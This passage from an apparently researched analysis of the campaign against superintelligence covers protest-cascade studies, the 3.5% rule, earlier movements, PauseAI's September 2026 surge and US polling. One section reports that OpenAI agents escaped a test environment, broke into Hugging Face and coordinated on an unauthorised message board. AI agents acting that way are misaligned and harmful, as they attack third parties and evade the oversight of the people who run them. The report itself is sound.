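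The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied how crowds can reveal hidden opinion. Her *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) examines the demonstrations that East Germans held in Leipzig on Monday evenings in 1989. The crowds grew from several thousand in September to about 70,000 on 9 October and to hundreds of thousands by early November, when the Berlin Wall opened. A dictatorship has no trustworthy polls, so each Monday's turnout gave people new evidence of how many others were discontented. Lohmann argued that the public also noticed who attended, and that a crowd of people who normally avoided politics was much stronger evidence of general discontent than a crowd of known dissidents.

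A march reveals less about public opinion in a democracy, where polls already measure it. It can still show how many people care enough to give up a Saturday, and Lohmann's argument suggests that nurses and accountants would make a stronger impression than the same number of full-time activists. But someone who expected thousands of marchers and sees a few hundred may conclude that the cause has less support than they thought.

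### Strangers and friends in Hong Kong

Granovetter and Kuran both assume that people become more willing to join a protest when they expect more others to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on the march of 1 July 2016 in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) and found that people became less willing to join when they expected a larger turnout.

A week before the march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed they thought would. The true share planning to go was 17%, and about seven in ten students had guessed too low. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys.

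When students who had guessed too low learned how many people planned to march, they expected a larger turnout and became less likely to go themselves. Students who had guessed too high came to expect a smaller turnout and became more likely to go. Chance would rarely produce either effect. The researchers did, however, rely on students to report truthfully whether they had marched. An unintended hint that the researchers approved of marching can't explain the pattern, because it would have made the students who heard of a larger turnout more eager to go.

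Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons. Some students may have felt they weren't needed at a march that would be big anyway. Students also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And going to a small march is a better way to show friends that one is committed. Consistent with that, students who went after learning that the march would be smaller than expected had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

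British and American marchers have little cause to fear a crackdown, but the other two reasons could easily apply to them. The researchers think people are most likely to leave marching to others when a protest is part of a long-running movement, as the marches against AI companies are. An organiser who advertises a huge expected turnout may therefore keep some sympathisers at home.

The experiment is less informative about very small protests. Tens of thousands of people joined the 2016 march, so no student needed to worry about standing in the street with a dozen others. Someone who would join only a march of at least 1,000 people would have gone whether 10% or 20% of their classmates did, but would have stayed away from every march Stop the AI Race has held in San Francisco. Threshold effects could therefore be strong in small protests without showing up in Cantoni and colleagues' experiment.

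The same four researchers, joined by Leonardo Bursztyn, then studied whether marching once leads people to march again. In 2017 they offered randomly chosen students HK$350, about US$45, to attend that year's march and help estimate the size of the crowd. They also varied how many students got the offer in each group of classmates taking the same subject in the same year. In some groups, half or three-quarters of the study's participants got the offer, and in others one student or none did. Of the 849 students with complete records, those who got the offer were about 10 percentage points more likely to march than those who didn't, of whom about 1% went.

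A year later, with no money on offer, students from the paid group were still about 5 points more likely to march. But the effect lasted only where at least half of a student's group had received the offer. It was about 8 points where three-quarters had and about 3 points where half had. Students who were the only ones in their groups to get the offer were, if anything, less likely to march the next year than classmates without it. Only about 40 students in the sample marched in 2018, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, though the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

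Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the students had changed their political views. But in the groups with many offers, students who had received one made more new or closer friendships with politically active people. They were also by far the most likely to carry out a plan to march, and over 40% of those who planned to go did. Friends can agree on a time and a meeting place, and it is embarrassing to back out.

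These results are more encouraging about dropout than about recruitment. Students without the offer were not noticeably more likely to march when many of their classmates had it, so the new marchers don't seem to have recruited others. But marching together did make people more likely to return. In the recruitment model, this means a higher return rate with r about the same.

The two experiments are compatible if strangers and friends affect people differently. Hearing that thousands of strangers will attend a protest can make people feel they aren't needed, while hearing that three friends are going makes attending more pleasant and staying home more awkward. Granovetter gave friends more weight by counting each of them twice. Suppose a woman will join a riot only if at least half the crowd is rioting. She would not join if 48 out of 100 people were. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends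 and 15 of those friends are rioting, counting friends twice gives 63 rioters out of 120, so she joins.

One of the researchers, Noam Yuchtman, told the American Economic Association that anyone who wants people to stay committed to a movement should organise through social groups. So an organiser with money for 20 train tickets to London would probably do better to offer them to one university department than to 20 strangers in different towns. Da Rui and Fournes also expect commitment to spread through personal contact.

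### A quarter of the group

Some laboratory experiments have found a tipping point. The best known is *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), by Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues. They put people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired them up to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name, so each group soon settled on one. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same new name. When these people made up less than about a quarter of a group, the old name survived. At about a quarter or more, most of the group switched to the new one.

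The result shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention, and that its success can come abruptly. But the 25% threshold isn't universal. In Centola and colleagues' own model, it changes with how many past rounds people remember. Participants also had a strong incentive to match their partner and didn't need to care which name they settled on. A legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence has to consider donors, a party and the economy, and gains nothing simply by agreeing with someone else.

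No campaign could realistically hope for the unwavering commitment of a quarter of the British population, about 17 million people. The finding is more useful for small settings where people do want to fit in. If a quarter of the staff at an AI company, or of a parliamentary party's members, talked about extinction as an ordinary policy problem, the others might start to find such talk normal.

### The 3.5% rule

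Campaigners of many kinds quote a much lower figure, 3.5%. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth observed that no government had withstood a challenge in which that share of its population took part during a peak event. Robson (2019) helped make this famous in *The '3.5% rule'*, which reported that protests of that size had never failed to bring about change.

The figure comes from research that Chenoweth began with Maria Stephan to compare armed and peaceful resistance. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth had expected violence to work better. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, says the original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them had aims such as overthrowing a government or winning territorial independence. Convergence points out that the data therefore excludes ordinary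 efforts to turn out voters. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones, mainly because they attracted more people.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth later warned against treating the figure as a target. It describes past movements and does not guarantee anything about future ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks that organisation, momentum and strategic leadership are probably as important as numbers, and that a movement often needs them before it can attract that many people.

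A large crowd may also be more a sign of a campaign's success than a cause of it. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, explains that when 3.5% of people are actively involved, a large part of the population probably sympathises with them. Protests also grow when a government is about to fall, because joining them looks safer and more worthwhile. A campaign that reached 3.5% by hiring enough coaches to transport protesters would lack this wider public sympathy.

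In Britain, with about 69 million people, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million. In the United States, with about 340 million, it is about 12 million. The London march of February 2026 would have needed about 8,000 times as many people at its peak to reach the British figure. Even the first Women's March, with more than 4 million people, reached only about a third of the American figure.

In the recruitment model, if a campaign starts with 100 people, each participant brings in 1.1 others, each round of recruitment takes three months and nobody drops out, it would take about 20 years for 2.4 million people to have taken part. If each participant brought in two others, it would take three and a half years. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, as ControlAI warns it could, there is time only for the faster campaign. Hong Kong's paid marchers showed no sign of recruiting at close to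 that rate.

The 3.5% rule would be a poor guide to a campaign for one law even if the campaign could turn out that many people. Mass resistance brings down a government when soldiers, officials and business leaders stop obeying or supporting it. A democratic government can refuse to ban superintelligence without using force against protesters. It can let them march, keep its majority in the legislature and wait for the next election, when the 96.5% of the population who did not protest also have a say.

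Reaching 3.5% participation doesn't guarantee success, and it isn't required either, since democracies pass many laws that nobody marched for. A campaign for a single bill could easily gain more from a few thousand organised voters in the districts of undecided legislators than from another 100,000 people in a capital city.

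## What made earlier movements grow, and what swelled this one in 2026

Several political movements have grown from a handful of people to a major force in about three years or less. Campaigners against superintelligence hope to do the same, and some thought this growth had begun in September 2026, when far more people than usual volunteered for PauseAI. Earlier movements give some idea of what sets off such growth and how often it changes policy.

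### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed something similar in 1979 as an amendment to an arms treaty, but the Senate shelved the treaty and the idea got little attention.

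By 1982 many more Americans were afraid of nuclear war. Ronald Reagan had become president and begun a large military build-up, and some of his officials talked publicly about surviving such a war. The freeze gave frightened people something easy to do close to home. In November 1980 organisers had put it to a vote in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where it won even in many towns that voted for Reagan the same day. In March 1982 about 160 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it. Churches, doctors' associations and older peace groups shared their members and mailing lists with the campaign, so it didn't have to find all its supporters itself.

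On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York. The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes that August, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. But the resolution only asked the president to negotiate a freeze, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. Members could therefore please both the movement and the president. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

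Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The movement shrank, and in 1987 its national organisation merged with an older peace group. That December Reagan signed a treaty to scrap intermediate-range missiles. Historians still disagree about how much credit for the treaty belongs to the movement and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Genetically modified crops

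European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops had a more lasting effect on policy, though they never drew a crowd that large. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of assuring the public it was safe. That autumn the first American GM soya arrived in Europe, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth already had staff who knew the subject, and consumer groups and small farmers joined them.

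The campaigners put much of their pressure on supermarkets. Rachel Schurman and William Munro argue in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) that European retailers were easy targets because they competed so hard for the same customers. A chain risked its reputation by defending GM ingredients and lost little by dropping them, since it could still buy ordinary soya. By the end of 1999 the big British chains had taken GM ingredients out of their own-brand food or promised to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The protests died down once governments had adopted much of what the protesters wanted, and European farmers still grow very few GM crops.

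Campaigners against superintelligence would find this hard to copy. GM companies needed official approval, so a few governments could stop them by refusing it, but in most countries a company can train an AI model without it. The European halt also didn't stop farmers in the United States and Argentina from planting GM soya. That was acceptable to people who mainly wanted to avoid eating it themselves, but a superintelligence built in another country would be just as dangerous to Europeans as one built at home.

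### The school climate strikes

The school climate strikes grew much faster. On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament. Sweden had just had a summer of extreme heat and forest fires, and an election was three weeks away. By 15 March 2019 more than a million people were striking in over 100 countries, so participation had doubled about every ten days on average. By comparison, PauseAI's British branch estimated in June 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling about every seven months.

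Any pupil could copy Thunberg's school strike on a Friday with a few friends and a cardboard sign. Students had already tried the same tactic in November 2015, at the start of the Paris climate conference. Although they claimed more than 50,000 participants worldwide, the strikes did not catch on. Nobody can say for certain why 2018 went differently. Thunberg was an unusually good speaker and came back every week, and that October a United Nations scientific report gave warnings about climate change new urgency.

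Organisers counted between 6 and 7.6 million people in the climate strikes of September 2019. Germany's government announced a package of climate measures on the day of the biggest strikes, and the European Commission proposed its Green Deal that December. Both also had other causes, including the success of green parties in that year's European elections. The strikers called the German package far too weak. The pandemic stopped mass gatherings in the spring of 2020, and the strikes never regained their size.

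### A million marchers and a war

On 15 February 2003, at least 6 million people in hundreds of cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. Activists from several countries had agreed to protest together only three months earlier, at a meeting in Florence. Police estimated the London crowd at 750,000 or more, over 1% of the British population. Britain joined the invasion less than five weeks later.

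Tony Blair had already committed to the war. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, supported it too, so he could win the vote in Parliament even though 139 of his own MPs rebelled. Voters had no chance to punish him before the war began. In Turkey, where the public was also strongly against the war and the governing party was split, parliament narrowly refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. Public opposition seems to have mattered more where politicians were already divided.

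American protests against the war continued for several years and then shrank. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, who surveyed protesters for *Party in the Street* (2015), found that many Democrats stopped protesting as their party won Congress and then the presidency, although the fighting went on. Campaigners against superintelligence could lose supporters in the same way if people assume that the new Democratic majority in Congress will deal with the issue.

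| | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | School climate strikes | Iraq war marches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One researcher's appeal, 1980 | Campaigns by a few environmental groups, 1996 | One student, 2018 | An activists' meeting, 2002 |
| Time to peak | Two years | Three years | 13 months | Three months |
| Trigger | Reagan's arms build-up | A food scandal, then imports of GM soya | Extreme heat and a UN report | A war expected within weeks |
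| Organisation | Local votes, churches and peace groups | Established groups with expert staff | Loose local groups, later helped by older ones | National coalitions of existing groups |
| Policy result | A House resolution that the Senate rejected | No new approvals for more than five years | Climate measures that also had other causes | Britain and the United States invaded |
| Decline | After the 1984 election | After stricter rules | During the pandemic | After the invasion began |

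### Movements nobody remembers

Three of these campaigns are well known because they grew, so they are poor evidence of what causes growth. Suppose 200 campaigns start and four become mass movements. All four have a simple demand and a national office, so anyone who studies only those four will recommend both. But if the other 196 also had simple demands, having one made no detectable difference. If half of those 196 had national offices, about 96% of the campaigns with an office stayed small.

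A better method is to compare each success with a similar attempt that failed. Hatfield's amendment and the 2015 school strike are useful for this because later campaigns repeated the same idea or tactic with much better results. In both cases, outside events had made people more worried by then. But the later organisers were also more persistent, and two pairs are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

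### When a sudden event helps

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. These opportunities pass quickly, so advocates who start drafting a proposal only after a disaster are often too late.

Thomas Birkland tested part of this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers who had been organised for years pressed for measures to reduce the damage from the next one. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law, then passed one 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez*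 ran aground in Alaska in 1989. On this evidence, prior organisation affects what results from the attention to a disaster, though it doesn't cause that attention.

An event can also create organisations where there were few before. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the towns around Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. He found that the accident led many residents who had not actively opposed nuclear power to join protest groups. He called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance".

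These findings suggest three explanations for a surge like the one in September 2026. If earlier organising caused it, sign-ups should have risen first where organisers were most active, and most newcomers should have come through someone they knew. If organising only let groups absorb newcomers, sign-ups should have followed the news everywhere, but places with established groups should have kept more of the people who joined. If organising hardly mattered, new groups should have appeared and grown as fast as old ones, and PauseAI's branches should have kept no more people than groups that began that week.

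### A break-in, a letter and a resignation

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have.

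Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of him, yet Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported the following week that his post had received more than 170 million views, though scrolling past a post can count as a view.

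More senior people had said much the same. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives view counts for two of them. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million views in two days. Like the 2015 school strike, these resignations can serve as a comparison, because the action was similar and the response much smaller.

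Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in September because it had turned against data centres. Three polling and research organisations dated that shift to February and March 2026. The shift explains why Coxon reached more people than Leike, but it doesn't fit Sharma's case well. He resigned just as opinion was turning and still reached only a fraction of Leike's audience. His warning was vaguer than Coxon's and covered other dangers besides AI, which may account for some of the difference.

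The incidents of that summer are probably a better explanation. When Sharma resigned, losing control of AI was mostly a prediction, but by September the public had read about agents breaking into a real company. Coxon's colleagues also backed him quickly, which may have made him harder to dismiss as one disgruntled employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI pursue its makers' goals, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

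Chance may have helped too. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a concept developed by Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A post that happens to reach a large audience early can set one off, while an equally good post disappears. Cascades can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so 170 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. The alarm may also fade, because people who adopted a belief mainly through repetition may drop it when the repetition stops.

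### What happened to sign-ups

In a 2025 announcement, PauseAI said it had grown to more than 600 members in two years, with chapters in 13 countries. By June 2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, or just under 50 a week. According to the article republished by Formosa Deportiva, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

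There is no separate sign-up figure for *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out so soon after the break-in that both may have contributed to the rise to 100 a week. The letter came from more than 1,100 insiders, some very senior, but at most it helped to double sign-ups. Sign-ups rose nearly sevenfold after one unknown researcher resigned. Support from senior employees evidently matters less to recruitment than a message that reaches people who don't follow the industry.

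*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported a much larger number on 18 September, saying that tens of thousands of people had signed up "in recent days", but it gives no source. That number may include people who joined a mailing list or signed a petition, and it cannot be a count of volunteers if the figure of 681 is right. The smaller figure is safer to use, though it comes from PauseAI itself. It averages 40 people for each of the 17 countries where PauseAI then had groups.

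### Did organisers cause it?

Earlier work by people worried about AI contributed to Coxon's success. As a young man he had belonged to London's rationalists, a community that has discussed dangerous AI for years. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says he decided to leave on his own, then took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statement. They included researchers at non-profits, some of whose funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Some defenders of the industry regard the episode as a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies.

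Friends sharing a post aren't enough to explain 170 million views, though, and much the same networks existed when Sharma resigned seven months earlier. Those networks also had little to do with marches or letters to legislators. If any earlier organising produced the surge, it was mostly the slow work of persuading researchers, some of whom then took jobs at AI companies. Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement, could reasonably cite that as support for working from the inside.

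The growth in September also fits the British branch's expectation that AI progress would bring in more new members than its own persuasion. In June, *One year of PauseAI UK* predicted that worried people would come to PauseAI because it was easy to find online and its name was already known. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that two people had attended its first protest in 2023, that growth had been fairly steady for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

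Organisations with no connection to superintelligence grew too. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about 100 years old and better known for defending green belts, says its supporter list rose from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres there. Its supporters study cooling systems and file requests for official documents. People who become alarmed seem to join whichever suitable organisation already exists, even if it was set up for something else. This is some evidence that organising mattered, but it doesn't show that PauseAI's methods are better than anyone else's.

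### Room for newcomers

In the June essay where they asked for money, da Rui and Fournes argued that a movement must build its capacity before an opportunity comes. They borrowed a phrase from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who call a sudden burst of mass participation a "moment of the whirlwind" and say only a prepared movement can use it. This is Kingdon's argument applied to volunteers. It was also a prediction, which deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards.

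PauseAI was only partly prepared. It had branches, trained organisers and a tool for emailing politicians, and it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the surge. But its money was due to run out in October. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, later said a donation would add about two months. PauseAI had used its system for contacting supporters quickly after major news only once, when Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos.

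On 14 September, Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged people working on AI safety to abandon their other work for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers. He said that his organisation was "capacity constrained" and needed help. PauseAI gives each new member an introductory call with a volunteer. If each call takes half an hour, 681 newcomers would need about 340 hours, or a week of full-time work for eight or nine people.

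Fournes had reason to hurry, but governments work more slowly. Within about two days of the resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister proposed a multinational treaty. A week later Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings". But the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI wrote that new legislation was unlikely before the end of the year. At the end of September President Trump said he wanted AI companies to police themselves. The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took 17 months, so the lack of a new AI law by December is weak evidence that the opportunity has passed.

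Kingdon would also expect campaigners to do better with a proposal that legislators could take up immediately. Sanders and Casar had announced such a proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence, five days before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams reports that Sanders then cited the researchers' warnings as evidence that the federal government had to intervene. The resignation came too late to have prompted the bill, but it may have given the sponsors a larger audience than they expected.

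### How many stayed

Neither PauseAI nor the press appears to have published a weekly figure for the period after September, or a count of how many new volunteers were still active in November. According to the early October article republished by Formosa Deportiva, some existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give much more time. That may matter as much as new volunteers, since an experienced volunteer can run a meeting or make introductory calls straight away.

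Many of the newcomers may leave. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. The applicants who went and those who withdrew differed mainly in experience and in whether they knew other participants, much less in how strongly they believed in the cause. Someone who fills in a form after reading an alarming post has the belief but often knows nobody in the group. PauseAI asks much less of people than Freedom Summer did, so knowing other members may matter less. Still, a local group would probably keep more newcomers if it introduced them to each other in their first week.

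Some of the new interest may also have little to do with superintelligence. After the surge, Miller handed out leaflets outside Brixton Underground station in London and called it "the easiest flyering we've ever done". The people who stopped to talk were worried about children's thinking skills and careless office work. Younger people were more likely to bring up AI killing everyone.

The British branch's march on 21 November is the only public sign of how many stayed. Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of people. *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, an article on the Russian site Подмосковье сегодня, cited an estimate of about 1,000 by a TASS news agency reporter, probably for the same event. PauseAI had brought about 150 of the 300 people at February's joint march. If its following had kept doubling every seven months, about 360 would have marched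 in November without Coxon's help.

That trend is doubtful, but it gives a rough benchmark. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* estimated that about 20, 20, 40 and 150 supporters of a pause attended four protests, which is too uneven to establish a steady rate. If the TASS reporter was right, the march was nearly three times as large as the trend would imply, and many of September's recruits probably came. If "hundreds" meant 300 or 400, the surge had added almost nobody to the crowd ten weeks later.

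PauseAI could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 681 took part in anything after their first month, with separate figures for cities that already had a local group. If a quarter stayed, that week brought in about 170 lasting volunteers, as many as 14 ordinary weeks would at the same retention rate.

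## What polls show about opposition to superintelligence

Marches against AI companies have drawn at most about a thousand people, but PauseAI says most of the public already wants AI slowed down. American polls support that claim. They are much less clear about whether most people want a ban on superintelligence, because the answer depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers.

### Building superintelligence

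In early September 2026 Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Sanders and Casar had just announced. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The firm published the results the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most respondents had probably answered before hearing his warning.

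The question covered both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Respondents who supported only the pause still had to accept or reject both, so 68% does not measure support for the ban alone. The description of superintelligence may also have affected the answers. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. If respondents read something similar, some may have objected more to the systems' resistance to shutdown than to their intelligence.

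Later that month Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by itself. The poll defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and didn't mention danger. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This is better evidence of what people think about superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that they want a law, because a voter could oppose companies building it and still expect Congress to write a bad ban, or prefer that the government build it.

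The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, just before it published its own call for a ban. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI is provably safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would always reject it. The institute separated these groups when it asked about "expert-level" AI: 40% wanted a halt until there was proof of safety, and 17% wanted nobody ever to build it. If opinion on superhuman AI divided in the same proportions, only about a fifth of adults wanted a permanent ban. Both groups could still support the same law today, because nobody has yet proved that superhuman AI would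 be safe and controllable.

The highest figure comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Among likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. But respondents heard no argument against the statement, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when agreeing has no consequences for them.

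The table puts the pollsters' own words in quotation marks.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, via Common Dreams | Published 9 September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Support for a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, via Mousicos | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
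| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% only with proof of safety and control, or never; 5% "as quickly as possible" |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

### How the same ban won and lost

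The AI Policy Institute's survey also shows how far a change of wording can move the result. In two of its questions, printed in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), likely voters had to choose between a ban and one other policy. The ban was worded almost identically in both. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research had proved that they would be safe.

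When the alternative was no regulation of AI systems, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", meaning compulsory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models, they preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%. Campaigners for a ban and industry lobbyists against it could therefore both truthfully cite a majority on their side.

The results are consistent. Guardrails also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, so voters as a whole rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting unregulated AI. That seems right, and it matters in Congress because legislators can nearly always choose a milder bill, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal to evaluate advanced AI.

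But the guardrails option would have required models to include protections that may be impossible to build, against extreme risks including AI "evading human control". Supporters of a ban want one because they think nobody knows how to build such protections. The guardrails option offered respondents both safety and new AI systems, so it is not surprising that most chose it. In a fairer test, pollsters would tell a random half of the respondents that experts disagree about whether guardrails can keep advanced AI under control. If many more of that half chose the ban, ControlAI would have good evidence that a lack of information reduces support for it.

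The ban in these questions was also broader than the one most campaigners want. It covered any system more powerful than today's, including an ordinary chatbot upgrade. It was closer to a pause, since it would end once research proved that more powerful systems were safe. A ban on superintelligence alone might poll better against guardrails, but the institute didn't ask about one.

The institute repeated the exercise with data centres. Respondents preferred a ban on new ones in their community to unregulated construction by 57% to 21%, but preferred construction with AI guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%. Support for the local ban fell by a third when a milder option was offered, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds. Opponents of data centres seem harder to satisfy with a compromise, which is another reason to doubt that they and the opponents of superintelligence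 want the same thing.

Democrats and Republicans also agree less about a ban than about the principle behind it. They were only one point apart on whether companies should demonstrate control first, but when the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats chose the ban, compared with 56% of Republicans. That gap already existed in June, three months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

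### Slowing AI down

Questions about the speed of AI development produce majorities more reliably. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

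In mid-September, a week after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development down but that very few wanted to end it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer.

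Support was lower when pollsters asked about a pause. Public First, a research firm in London, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in the same month. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump's voters. A pause means stopping work, while "slowing down" can mean anything from an extra month of testing to a treaty.

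A year earlier, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from researchers, the Future of Life Institute had found 64% in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. Politico's lower figure of 48% therefore probably doesn't mean that people had become less worried. The institute's pause would last until someone proved the technology safe, which makes it easier to support, and its respondents had first read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. The institute also campaigns for restrictions and chose the questions, but the surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much this affected the result.

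"Don't know" answers explain some of the other gaps. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI and offered "not sure" as an answer, which 15% chose. Another 57% said "too fast", seven points fewer than in the AP-NORC poll. Excluding those who weren't sure raises that share to 67% (57 divided by 85), close to AP-NORC's figure. Excluding the 22% who didn't know in the Politico poll raises support for a pause from 48% to about 61%. But a campaign can't count undecided people as supporters, because some have never thought about the subject and might oppose a pause once they had heard both sides.

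People can also want slower progress and still be optimistic about AI. Blue Rose's respondents were almost evenly divided about the future of AI, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, via Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October 2026; adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
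| Reuters/Ipsos, via The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | What should happen to the pace of AI development | Most would slow it, very few would stop it |
| Public First for Politico, via The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | Whether to pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
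| Blue Rose Research | March 2026; 6,594 people | Opinion of AI's "current pace" | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
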